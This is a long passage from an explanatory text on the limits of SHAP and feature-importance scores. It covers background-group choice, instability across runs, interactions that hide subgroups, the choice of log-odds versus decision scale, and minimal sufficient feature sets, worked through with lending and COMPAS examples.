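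Real tree models are less flexible than these functions. A tree trained on 1,000 borrowers has at most 1,000 leaves, and a forest of such trees is equivalent to a single tree that is much deeper but still finite. The positive half of the theorem therefore applies to real models, provided the reader knows a limit on their depth. However, this guarantee is weak. The proof uses about a billion cases for trees of depth 30, and an explanation counts as informative if it rules out anything at all, even something unlikely or irrelevant.

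A better objection is that training favors some of the functions a tree can represent over others. Most lenders' models probably treat similar applicants similarly, and a reader who assumes this can learn something from Dana's scores, though not with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave such arguments from probability for future work. The assumption is also less safe than it sounds. They show a random forest whose decision changes at one point and changes back after a tiny move away from it. The proof also does not carry over directly to yes-or-no features, because many applicants share exactly the same values and their records can match the mixtures.

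Günther and colleagues still consider SHAP a useful heuristic for exploring data or finding errors in code. They object to high-stakes uses, where people expect reliable conclusions. There, they recommend accompanying the explanation with facts about the model, such as how complex it is or how quickly its output can change. This seems right, although a lender that can prove such facts about its model may have less need for SHAP.

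### Compared with whom?

Dana's SHAP values changed when we compared her with different applicants. This is true of SHAP in general because a marginal SHAP value is the average of many comparisons, each with a single background case, as *The Explanation Game* proves.

The paper illustrates this with a high-income borrower whom a Lending Club model would reject, with a predicted default risk of 0.28. It compares her with all applicants and then only with those the model would accept.

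| | All applicants | Accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| SHAP value of recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| SHAP value of address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| SHAP value of debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| SHAP value of credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| SHAP value of income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Three features that seem irrelevant in the first comparison contribute to the gap in the second. The second comparison is closer to what a rejected borrower wants to know, because it leaves out other rejected people.

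The sign of a score can also change with the comparison group. Woźnica and colleagues explained a model's valuation of the goalkeeper Yuriy Lodygin, whose reflexes are rated 82. When he is compared with all footballers, his reflexes add a lot to the valuation, since most players are not goalkeepers. They add less when he is compared with other goalkeepers, and they lower the valuation when he is compared with the most valuable goalkeepers. In the same paper, the sign for an applicant's use of revolving credit depended on whether the researchers compared him with people who had defaulted or people who had repaid.

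Using the whole dataset as the background can hide rare but important comparisons. *The Explanation Game* examines a prediction of low income for a well-educated person with no capital gains, in data where over 90% of people have none. The person's SHAP value for capital gains is only −0.03. Nearly all of this comes from 4.4% of the background cases, where the average is −0.70, a pattern the paper describes as "washed out in the average". Drawing background values evenly from the whole possible range gives these comparisons too much weight, because almost every imaginary person then has capital gains. The feature's value becomes −0.79, which is nearly the whole explanation.

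Some analysts use one reference case instead of a group. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives the example of a model that adds up its inputs. An input of 3 gets a SHAP value of 3 when the reference is all zeros, but about −2 when the background is spread evenly between 0 and 10. Zero seems the natural reference here only because we know how the model works. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites Google's advice to use a single reference only when it is informative for the comparison.

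Some researchers choose background cases that resemble the one they are explaining. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) does this for unusual electricity readings, so that each is compared with readings from similar conditions. This can make the explanation more relevant, but it can also remove the differences that need explaining. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* found that a background centred on the explained case gives nonzero values only when the model curves strongly around that case.

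According to *RelShap*, using the training data or the full dataset as the background makes a negligible difference if the two have the same distribution. The risk comes from a background that differs from the training data, including one somebody has deliberately skewed.

### How often SHAP's answer changes

Even after an analyst chooses the right group, SHAP programs usually draw a small sample from it, often 100 cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, first released in January 2026, measures how much the explanation depends on that draw. The researchers trained decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and two kinds of neural network on two credit datasets, an income dataset and a diabetes dataset, with between 392 and 45,960 people each. They kept the model fixed, computed each explanation five times with different random seeds for the background sample, and compared all ten pairs of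 runs. In separate runs, they kept the explainer's settings fixed and retrained the model.

The rankings often changed even though the sizes of the scores changed little. The results below come from running KernelSHAP on a transformer, the less stable kind of neural network, with 100 randomly drawn background cases.

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different top three features | People whose top feature changed at least once in five runs |
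|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 67.7% |

The last dataset has only ten features, so KernelSHAP could evaluate all 1,024 coalitions. The disagreement there must therefore come mainly from the background cases. Only 6.7% of borrowers in the dataset fell seriously behind on their payments. The researchers suggest that many scores are small and close together, so tiny changes reorder them. A reader who wants to know roughly how much each feature contributed can probably ignore such changes, but they matter to a lender that must name the main reason for a refusal.

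Explanations of confident predictions were usually more stable, but not always. One German Credit applicant had a predicted 94% chance of being a bad risk, yet two runs gave top-three lists with no features in common. This case was extreme; for the median applicant, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than redrawing the background on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. A lender with plenty of data may therefore gain more from a larger background than from a more stable model. For the transformer on Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 cases to 1,600 reduced disagreement about the top three features from 49% to 19%.

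Replacing the background with a few representative points, found by k-means clustering, made the runs agree much more closely, but the explanations often differed from those based on the full training data. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 89% of the k-means explanations had a different top three from the full-data explanation, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. The k-means points represent a different population from the full training data, so the scores are consistent but measure something slightly different.

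### Naming the group, the region and the spread

The simplest remedy is to name the reference group beside every SHAP value. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that a useful interpretation requires access to the background data. "15 points lower than the average applicant earning under £40,000, because of time at address" is much clearer than "−15". Whoever writes the explanation still chooses the group, however. A lender could choose one that makes an awkward feature look unimportant, so an auditor should be able to recompute the scores with a different group.

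If analysts calculate global scores separately for different regions of the data, they can report the share of the data each score covers. For feature A, "0.40 for the 2% of applicants with a note on file" is more useful than an overall score of 0.008. The lender could also report debt separately for incomes below and above £40,000. However, a sample of 1,000 applicants contains only about 20 files with notes, so the regional score will be less certain than the overall one. The analyst also has to find the right regions, and opposite effects can still cancel within them. *The Explanation Game* found the 4.4% with large capital gains by grouping background cases that give similar SHAP values, but its clusters have no simple description. Bewley and colleagues' method uses the splits of a tree to define regions, so each region has a rule that people can read.

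Reporting the spread shows how much an explanation depends on sampling. Because a marginal SHAP value is an average over N background cases, *The Explanation Game* can calculate a 95% interval without running the model again:

SHAP value ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the single comparisons / √N

For one prediction of hourly bicycle rentals, using 100 background cases gave an interval of −36 to 15 for the SHAP value of the hour of the day, so even its sign was uncertain. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1. But a narrow interval around an average does not show that the individual comparisons agree. The small average is misleading here because the hour had the largest effect of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons, sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

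*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* recommends repeating the whole calculation and reporting the range of scores and ranks. This is its report for the German Credit applicant with the 94% prediction:

| Feature | Range of SHAP values | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
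| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

None of the six features in the table was reliably among the top three, so the lender should not present one of them as the main reason. Any single run would still have given this applicant three apparently clear reasons. Such reports take a long time to compute for large models. One run over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so five runs would take about five days. When the model is a forest or the dataset is small, the full background is often a better use of computing time because it removes this source of variation instead of measuring it.

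## Subgroups that importance scores do not show

Two models can have identical importance scores and still approve different groups of people, because each score describes a single feature, while a model's output may depend on which values occur together.

### A product and an average

Suppose a lender records two facts about each application. The feature x₁ is 1 if the applicant has a permanent job and −1 if she is on a short contract. The feature x₂ is 1 for a long loan and −1 for a short one. All four combinations are equally common. Model f multiplies the two features and model g averages them:

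f = x₁ × x₂

g = (x₁ + x₂) / 2

The lender approves applications with an output above 0. Model f therefore approves long loans for people with permanent jobs and short loans for people on short contracts. Model g approves only long loans for people with permanent jobs. The table gives the outputs, with the SHAP values of the job and the loan in brackets.

| Job | Loan | Model f | Model g |
|---|---|---|---|
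| Permanent (1) | Long (1) | 1, approved (0.5, 0.5) | 1, approved (0.5, 0.5) |
| Permanent (1) | Short (−1) | −1, refused (−0.5, −0.5) | 0, refused (0.5, −0.5) |
| Short contract (−1) | Long (1) | −1, refused (−0.5, −0.5) | 0, refused (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Short contract (−1) | Short (−1) | 1, approved (0.5, 0.5) | −1, refused (−0.5, −0.5) |

In f, knowing only one feature leaves the average output at 0, so the feature that becomes known second accounts for the whole output. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature half of the output. In g, each feature's SHAP value is half the feature's value. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.5 for both features in both models, so the two bar charts are identical.

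Impurity importance doesn't distinguish the models either. When a tree learns the outputs of f, its first split leaves equal numbers of 1s and −1s in each branch. The variance stays at 1, so the first feature gets no credit. The next split removes all the variance, so the other feature gets all the credit. If the program breaks the tie for the first split at random, each feature comes first in about half of the trees, and both get 50% of the forest's total. In g, each feature reduces the variance by 0.25 whether the tree splits on it first or second, so each share is again 50%.

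Permutation importance also ranks the features equally within each model. If the models' outputs are the true outcomes, shuffling either feature raises the average squared error by 2 in f and by 0.5 in g. In a model that only adds up independent effects, permutation importance is twice the average squared SHAP value, as it is in g (2 × 0.25). In f it is eight times the average squared SHAP value, so an analyst who has both measures can tell that the features interact, but not who benefits.

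The applicants that f approves form two separate regions, with opposite jobs and opposite loans. A list of single-feature scores leaves out which values combine, so it cannot show that there are two regions. Each region contains a quarter of all applicants, so the omission is not a matter of rare cases being averaged out.

Local SHAP values don't fully solve the problem, because both approved groups in f have the same pair of values, (0.5, 0.5). If a letter printed the feature values beside the scores, one applicant would see that her permanent job and long loan each added 0.5, and another would see that her short contract and short loan did. But the first applicant would not learn from the letter that the lender would have refused her a short loan.

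Recomputing SHAP values for slightly different applicants may not help either. To get the SHAP trace that *InstaSHAP* defines around one case, an analyst changes each feature separately and adds up the changed features' SHAP values. When features interact, two functions can have the same trace, and an analyst who uses only the trace cannot tell them apart. For example, around an applicant with a permanent job who wants a long loan, the trace of model f is x₁/2 + x₂/2, which is also the formula for model g.

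### Averages that hide opposite effects

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, use the term aggregation bias for what happens when a global explanation averages over cases with different effects and does not represent many of them. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises by 3 for each unit of x₁ when x₃ is positive and falls by 3 when it is not. A neural network trained on this simulation explained 94% of the variance in new data, but its average prediction hardly changed as x₁ varied. A SHAP bar chart would give x₁ a visible bar, because it ignores the signs of the SHAP values, but it would not show that the effect reverses.

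Their method, GADGET, looks for regions where a feature affects everybody in roughly the same way:

1. Vary one feature for each case and record the outputs, which gives one curve per case. Subtract each curve's own average, so that only its shape remains.
2. Measure how far the curves lie from the average curve. This is the heterogeneity that interactions cause.
3. Try many possible splits of the data, and keep the one that leaves the curves within each branch most alike.
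4. Repeat within each branch until further splits bring little improvement.

In f, half of the curves for the job rise from −1 to 1 and the other half fall from 1 to −1. A single split on the loan makes all the curves in each branch identical. In g, the curves already have the same shape, so no split is needed. An ordinary decision tree finds no useful first split in f because it chooses splits by differences in the output, whereas GADGET chooses them by differences in a feature's effect.

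Herbinger and colleagues also applied GADGET to a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from ten features. GADGET split the data once, into working days and other days, which removed 88% of the heterogeneity. On working days the predictions peak at rush hour and fall around noon, while on other days the pattern is roughly the opposite. The average curve for the hour does not show this difference, and a high importance score would not show it either.

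Their other example uses the same COMPAS records and features that Fisher and colleagues used. They trained a model to predict whether COMPAS rated a defendant's risk of violent reoffending as high or low. GADGET split the defendants by age, at about 32, and then by number of prior offences, which removed 86% of the heterogeneity. The predicted risk fell quickly with age for people with few prior offences, and was low by 32, but it fell only slowly for those with more than four.

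On average, the model predicted only a slightly higher risk for African American defendants than for white ones. The differences by ethnicity and sex were larger in two of the four regions, one with older defendants who had many prior offences and one with younger defendants who had few. An auditor who saw only the average difference could miss these larger differences. However, the model imitates COMPAS, so its regions may not exist in COMPAS itself. The regional differences also don't show whether ethnicity matters because of bias in the data, which Herbinger and colleagues raise only as a possibility.

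### Features that matter more to some groups

Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, search for subgroups in which a feature's importance is unusual. They illustrate the idea with an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. Suppose that schools steer bright students towards finance in the majority group and towards mathematics in a minority. A program that looks for finance students will find most of the bright students but miss those in the minority. Studying mathematics is a strong signal in one group and useless in the other. For SHAP and similar local scores, they define

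feature importance disparity = | average score in the subgroup − average score in the whole dataset |

Their algorithm describes subgroups by weighted combinations of protected characteristics, such as race, sex and marital status. There are too many combinations to check individually, so the algorithm turns the search into a series of classification problems that standard software can handle. They tested it on four datasets, using COMPAS data for two predictions. The table gives the largest disparities they found with SHAP, measured on cases the search had not used.

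| Prediction | Feature | Average SHAP value, everyone | Average SHAP value, subgroup | Subgroup's share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student performance | Absences | −0.15 | −2.1 | 2% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | Age | 0.012 | 0.41 | 4% |
| COMPAS risk score | Age | 0.06 | 2.35 | 7% |
| Opening a bank deposit | Interest rate between banks | −0.004 | 0.016 | 3% |
| Income (Folktables) | Education | 0.023 | 0.15 | 3% |

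In about half of the comparisons, combining characteristics uncovered a larger disparity than searching one characteristic at a time.

Chang and colleagues examined one COMPAS subgroup in more detail. It made up about 9% of the training data and consisted largely of Native American and African American men. A random forest relied much more on the number of prior offences when predicting whether they would reoffend. Its accuracy was about 1% lower for them than for everyone, and its false positive rate was about 1% higher. Training a separate model for the subgroup raised accuracy by 7%, reduced false positives by 7.5%, and more than halved the disparity. Removing prior offences from the original model reduced the unfairness moderately but made its predictions noticeably worse.

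A subgroup can have a large disparity even when the model applies the same rule to everyone. SHAP values keep their signs in this calculation, so their average over everybody is usually close to zero, and any subgroup with unusual values of a feature will stand out. Model g applies the same simple formula to everyone, but people with permanent jobs have an average SHAP value of 0.5 for the job, compared with 0 for all applicants. Each of the four groups in the lending example has a disparity of exactly 0.5 for both features, in both f and g. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between a feature and the protected characteristics can produce a disparity, and they describe their method as a guide to where to investigate. An analyst could then check for interactions, for example by comparing the shapes of the feature's curves inside and outside the subgroup.

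### Clustering local explanations

Defenders of SHAP can reply that the subgroups disappear only when we average SHAP values across cases. Each case has its own values, and a clustering program can group cases with similar ones. People in the same cluster received similar predictions for similar reasons.

Schulz, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Clusters in Explanation Space*, used this idea to look for subtypes of disease. To test it, they merged several known classes into one in each dataset. They trained a random forest to predict the merged class, without the original class labels, and clustered the SHAP values of its predictions. The table shows how well the clusters matched the original classes, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match.

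| Data | Clusters from the raw data | Clusters from SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Photos of clothing | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Brain scans | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Gene activity in tumours | 0.10 | 0.68 |

The tumour result is impressive because most of the 60,000-plus measurements for each of the 8,500 patients were probably irrelevant to the subtypes. Irrelevant measurements get SHAP values near zero, so they don't obscure the differences that affect the prediction. Compressing the SHAP values to two dimensions before clustering raised the match for the artificial data to 0.97, but the match for the brain scans stayed at 0.12 to 0.15.

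The design of the brain scan test may explain part of its poor result. The merged class contained the youngest and the oldest quarter of participants, and the forest had to distinguish them from the middle half. If very high and very low amounts of grey matter both make the forest more likely to predict the merged class, both get positive SHAP values, so young and old people look alike in those values. This can happen even without an interaction. But age groups may also be hard to recognise from the 164 brain measurements, since clustering the raw data did even worse.

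In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, Lin and Fukuyama (2026) built a test that looks very similar to model f. They generated 1,500 cases with ten features, each between −5 and 5, and assigned them to three classes. A case usually belonged to Class 1 if x₁ and x₂ were both positive, to Class 2 if both were negative, and to Class 3 if their signs differed, so Class 3 contained two opposite groups. A decision tree, XGBoost and a neural network classified 89%, 94% and 96% of new cases correctly. Clustering the models' SHAP values recovered both groups in Class 3, although the raw data showed no meaningful clusters. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) reports the same outcome in a similar simulation.

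This succeeds because the formulas contain more than a product. The score for Class 1 is

4x₁x₂ + 4x₁ + 4x₂ + smaller terms for the other features

Because the features are independent and have mean 0, SHAP splits the product term equally between them and credits each feature with its own separate term. The SHAP value of x₁ is 4x₁ + 2x₁x₂, and that of x₂ is 4x₂ + 2x₁x₂. The table compares two opposite members of Class 3, with and without the separate terms.

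| SHAP values of x₁ and x₂ | x₁ = 3, x₂ = −3 | x₁ = −3, x₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full formula | −6 and −30 | −30 and −6 |
| Product only | −18 and −18 | −18 and −18 |

The two cases have clearly different SHAP values under the full formula but identical ones under f, which contains only the product, so no clustering program can separate them using the values from f. Clustering SHAP values therefore recovers subgroups when different features put them in the same class, but it can fail when the subgroups differ only in which values combine.

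The exact match in f also depends on balanced data. If 80% of applicants had permanent jobs and half still wanted long loans, the SHAP values for the job and the loan would be 0.2 and 0.8 for approved permanent employees, and 0.8 and 0.2 for approved contract workers, so clustering could separate the two groups. A different background can have the same effect, as Sarpong and Commey found when they changed the reference case for a product. If the background is a refused applicant with a permanent job who wants a short loan, the values become (0, 2) for the permanent employees and (2, 0) for the contract workers. An analyst who suspects hidden groups could therefore repeat the clustering with several backgrounds.

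Clusters can also reflect the type of model instead of real subgroups. Lin and Fukuyama found that SHAP values from a single decision tree form a cluster for each leaf. On photos of handwritten digits, a neural network was the most accurate model, at 98%, but only four of the ten digits formed their own clusters in its SHAP values. They attribute this to the same stroke falling on different pixels in different photos, which changes the SHAP values even when the digit is the same. They also warn that UMAP, a popular program for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, can create false clusters.

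In the same paper, XGBoost's explanations divided Alzheimer's patients into two subgroups. The model relied more on a clinical dementia rating for one subgroup and on a short test of mental abilities for the other. Lin and Fukuyama suggest the subgroups might respond to different treatments. This suggestion goes well beyond the evidence, because the clusters show which test the model relied on more, not what is wrong with the patients. The SHAP values of a neural network trained on similar data showed a continuous progression towards Alzheimer's disease instead of separate subgroups.

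### What interaction scores recover

Shapley interaction scores, such as SHAP interaction values, start with this difference for each pair of features, where S is a set of other known features:

v(S and both features) − v(S and the first) − v(S and the second) + v(S)

They then take a weighted average over all the sets S. With only two features, S is empty. For an applicant with a permanent job who wants a long loan, f gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 and g gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, so interaction scores distinguish the two models. They do not separate the two approved groups in f, since both score 1, but they show the analyst which pair of features to examine. A table of the average output for each combination of job and loan would then reveal both groups.

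The score does not show how two features work together. Oh (2026) points out in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that opposite rules can produce the same number. Suppose half of all applicants have savings and half have a guarantor, independently of each other. One lender approves anyone with at least one of these. For an applicant with both, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. Another lender requires both. For an applicant with savings but no guarantor, the interaction is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. The first applicant would be approved with her guarantor alone, but the second can't benefit from her savings without a guarantor, so they need very different advice.

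To distinguish such cases, Oh compares a feature's effect in two settings, first when the other values come from background cases and then when they come from the person herself. The method also measures what the other features achieve without it. It then gives each feature one of six labels:

- inactive: it has no relevant effect in either setting
- standalone: it has about the same effect in both
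- amplified: the person's other values strengthen its effect
- redundant: they weaken its effect because they already do the same job
- gated: they weaken its effect without replacing it
- reversed: they change its direction

In tests with known rules, interaction scores alone never distinguished redundant features from gated ones, while the labels identified them correctly about three quarters of the time. On real data, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values had different labels. This suggests the problem in the lending example is common, although the exact share depends on the smallest effect the user considers relevant. In Oh's tests, the method was also slightly worse than ordinary interaction scores at finding which pairs interact. For the approved applicants, the method labels both features amplified in f and standalone in g, but it gives the two approved groups in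 f the same labels.

The number of pairwise interaction scores rises quickly with the number of features. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, too many for anyone to read. Oh's program first ranks the features by how strongly they interact with all the others, then examines pairs only among the top 12, which leaves 66 pairs. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) describes another check, the Shapley residual, which measures how far a model departs from adding up its features. Calculating it exactly takes too much computation for language models, so the paper uses an approximation based on pairs.

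Scores for pairs of features are not enough when three features matter only together. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) study a model whose output is 1 if an odd number of three yes-or-no features are "yes", and 0 otherwise. Knowing any two of the features tells us nothing about the output. Some interaction scores give every pair 0, which hides the joint effect. Others give each pair +1/4 or −1/4, as if pairs mattered separately. They acknowledge that this is an exact result for a particular kind of model, so it doesn't show that pair scores always fail. Their alternative records how much each feature reduces the model's error by itself, in the best context, and in the worst context. It correctly shows that the three features help only in combination, but calculating it exactly requires evaluating every subset of the features.

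### Regional effects and rules

Regional methods such as GADGET give a separate curve for each subgroup and a rule that defines the subgroup. For f, they would show that a permanent job raises the output for long loans and lowers it for short ones, which is enough to work out both approved groups.

We can also measure how much an explanation leaves out. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that reports how much of the variation in a model's outputs its curves reproduce. For a neural network that predicts bicycle rentals, one curve per feature reproduced 70.3%. Allowing different curves in different regions raised this to 90.2%, mostly by giving the hour separate curves for working days and other days. In the lending example, one curve per feature would reproduce all of the variation in g and none of the variation in f. A lender could publish this percentage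 beside its importance scores to warn readers when the scores do not show important combinations.

*REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) finds regions for one feature at a time. Each feature gets regions that suit it, but a reader interested in several features may have to remember several divisions of the data. GADGET can use one set of regions for many features, which is easier to remember but may split a feature that does not need splitting. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions where two kinds of explanation agree, since interactions are one reason they disagree. *Regional Explanations* (2026) groups cases by their importance scores and measures how much the error in each group rises without a feature. Because it starts from single-feature scores, it might merge the two approved groups in f. The paper suggests adding interactions to the scores used for grouping.

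Rules can also describe decisions directly. For a contract worker whom f approves, the anchors method of Ribeiro and colleagues gives the rule "short contract and short loan". This rule covers 25% of applicants, and f approves all of them. An approved permanent employee gets a different rule. *User Profiles of Sleep Disorder Sufferers* (2025) combines rules with SHAP scores. The scores did not clearly distinguish its clusters of patients, so of the ten highest-scoring features, it kept only those that also appeared in logical rules for each cluster.

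| Method | Distinguishes f from g? | Separates the two approved groups in f? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global scores for single features | No, if the analyst compares only rankings or SHAP bar charts | No | Low |
| Clusters of SHAP values | Yes | Not with balanced data | Clusters need checking and have no ready-made description |
| Interaction scores for pairs | Yes | Only after a look at the outputs for each combination | Many pairs, and misleading results for larger combinations |
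| Regional effects | Yes | Yes | Several curves per feature, and a search that can miss regions |
| Anchors | Yes | Yes | One rule for each explained case, with no overview of the model |

Finding regional effects often takes only modest computation. The program that Gkolemis and colleagues describe runs the model once to build the curves and can then search for regions without running it again. Starting from SHAP values takes more computation. In one of the simulations by Herbinger and colleagues, the effect of x₁ depended on up to three other features. GADGET with SHAP values found the second level of regions in only 10% of runs, compared with about 90% for the other methods. SHAP divides a joint effect among all the features that produce it, so larger combinations count for less. Recalculating the SHAP values after each split raised the figure to 87% but takes much longer. Herbinger and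 colleagues also recommend first testing which features interact by repeatedly shuffling the outcomes and retraining the model, which they did 200 times in their examples.

Searching one split at a time can still fail. Suppose a model multiplies three features that each take the values 1 and −1, and REPID looks for regions in which x₁ has a consistent effect. After a split on either x₂ or x₃, half of the curves in each branch still rise and half still fall. Neither split helps, so the search stops, although splitting on both would have explained the model completely. Real interactions are rarely this balanced, and the simulation with up to four interacting features shows that the search can often find complicated regions. But an analyst who finds no regions should check how much of the model's variation the curves reproduce before concluding that there are none.

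Very small regions are harder to find and describe. Herbinger and colleagues say that GADGET works well when interactions are "not overly local" and cases fall into groups with similar effects. More splits make each curve more accurate for the cases it covers, but each curve is based on fewer cases and there are more curves to read. For a spam filter with 57 features, they narrowed the analysis to 12 and divided the emails into five regions, which removed 67% of the heterogeneity.

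A lender that can replace its model could build the regions into the new one. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes such a model, which adds up one curve per feature but lets each curve depend on simple conditions, such as whether it is a working day. On 24 datasets, it was never less accurate than a model with a single curve per feature, and on more than half of them it matched or beat a model with separate terms for pairs of features. In a study of 25 people, participants answered questions more accurately from its curves than from heatmaps of feature pairs. The curves are the model itself, so there is no approximation to check, but they cannot explain decisions the lender's old model has already made.

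## From an importance score to a decision

SHAP values show how much each feature contributes to the difference between a model's output and its average output, but the decision to refuse an applicant also depends on a threshold that SHAP does not use. The lender refused Dana because her credit score of 53 is below its threshold of 60. If the lender lowered the threshold to 50, it would approve her, but her SHAP values would stay the same, including the −15 for her short time at her address.

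Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that explaining a prediction and explaining a decision are different tasks. Decisions also often depend on more than the output of a single model. A lender may accept a fairly risky applicant who will pay a high interest rate. A shop deciding whom to send a promotion may multiply one model's probability of a purchase by another model's estimate of its size, so explaining either model alone would leave out part of the decision.

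Readers of an importance score can easily confuse a feature's contribution, its relevance, and the output's sensitivity to it. SHAP measures contribution, which is the feature's share of the difference between the model's output and the average output. A feature is relevant if it helps to guarantee the decision. The output is sensitive to a feature if changing the feature's value would change the output.

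### Log-odds, probabilities and decisions

Many classifiers first compute log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the outcome. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of 1 to 73%. SHAP can explain the log-odds, the probability or the final decision, and the feature ranking can depend on which one the analyst chooses.

Suppose a model of repayment starts with log-odds of −7, adds 6 for applicants with no past default and adds 2 for those with a permanent job. The lender approves applicants with log-odds of at least 0, so approval requires both. Eighty percent of applicants have no past default, half have a permanent job, and the two features are independent. The table explains the outputs for an applicant who has both.

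| Output | Applicant | Average | SHAP value of no past default | SHAP value of permanent job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Probability | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Decision (1 = approved) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The applicant's clean record ranks first for the log-odds, but her permanent job is 1.7 times as important as the record for the probability and three times as important for the decision. A past default would lower her log-odds by 6, three times as much as losing the job. Because her probability can't fall below zero, the default would lower it by only 72 percentage points, compared with 46 for losing the job. Half of applicants lack a permanent job and only a fifth have a past default, so the job has the larger effect on average.

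The sign of a SHAP value can also depend on whether it explains a model's score or the decision based on that score. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derived formulas for models that add two independent, normally distributed features. Suppose the features have averages of 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, and the lender approves an applicant if their sum plus 1 is at least 0. For an applicant who is average in both, the SHAP values are zero for the sum but +0.24 and +0.09 for the decision, because learning that a feature is average rules out the very low values that lead to refusals.

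The SHAP values for the decision also jump at the decision boundary. When an applicant crosses from refusal to approval, both values rise by 0.5, so two nearly identical applicants can get very different explanations.

The best scale depends on the purpose. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that the order of the important features in a summary plot can differ between log-odds and probabilities. It notes that probabilities can be useful for communicating scientific findings, but that log-odds are also a natural choice. Probabilities can hide evidence when a model is already confident. In an example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), two redundant cues support a prediction. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so SHAP values for the probability make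 both cues look weak. SHAP's software offers both scales, so a reader needs to know which one the analyst used.

### Minimal sufficient sets

A set of features is sufficient for a decision if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

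Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, show how to find these sets for a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, which has 16 possible inputs. They explain the output for the input where all four features are 0. Only two of the 16 inputs have zeros for features 2, 3 and 4, and both give the same output, so these three features are sufficient. If any one of the three can vary, some inputs give the other output, so the set is also minimal. With many features, there are too many inputs to list. Faster methods exist for some kinds of model, but for others the problem is computationally hard.

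SHAP can give a non-zero value to an irrelevant feature even in a simple model. The lender from earlier approves anyone with savings (x₁ = 1) or a guarantor (x₂ = 1). Half of all applicants have savings and, independently, half have a guarantor. One applicant has savings but no guarantor.

| Known features | Average output | Is approval guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | No |
| Savings | 1 | Yes |
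| No guarantor | 0.5 | No |
| Both | 1 | Yes |

SHAP value of savings = [(1 − 0.75) + (1 − 0.5)] / 2 = 0.375

SHAP value of the missing guarantor = [(0.5 − 0.75) + (1 − 1)] / 2 = −0.125

The only minimal sufficient set contains just the savings. The guarantor is irrelevant to this approval because the lender would approve the applicant with or without one, yet the guarantor has a SHAP value of −0.125.

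We can also ask which minimal sets of features could reverse a decision if their values changed. Every minimal sufficient set shares at least one feature with each of these reversing sets, since otherwise the decision could change while the features that guarantee it stayed fixed. Dana could reverse her refusal by changing any one of her income, her time at the address or her debt. Any sufficient set must therefore contain all three, so all three are relevant, including the debt that SHAP counts in her favour.

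### The critique by Huang and Marques-Silva

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared exact Shapley values with feature relevance in small yes-or-no models. They found that some irrelevant features had non-zero values, some relevant features had values of zero, and some irrelevant features ranked above relevant ones. They concluded that Shapley values mislead people about which features matter.

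Their second paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), proves that these mismatches also occur in models with arbitrarily many features. One proof combines a strict rule and a lenient rule, with a new feature that determines which applies. The new feature is irrelevant to a case that both rules reject, but it still gets a non-zero Shapley value because the lenient rule accepts more cases on average.

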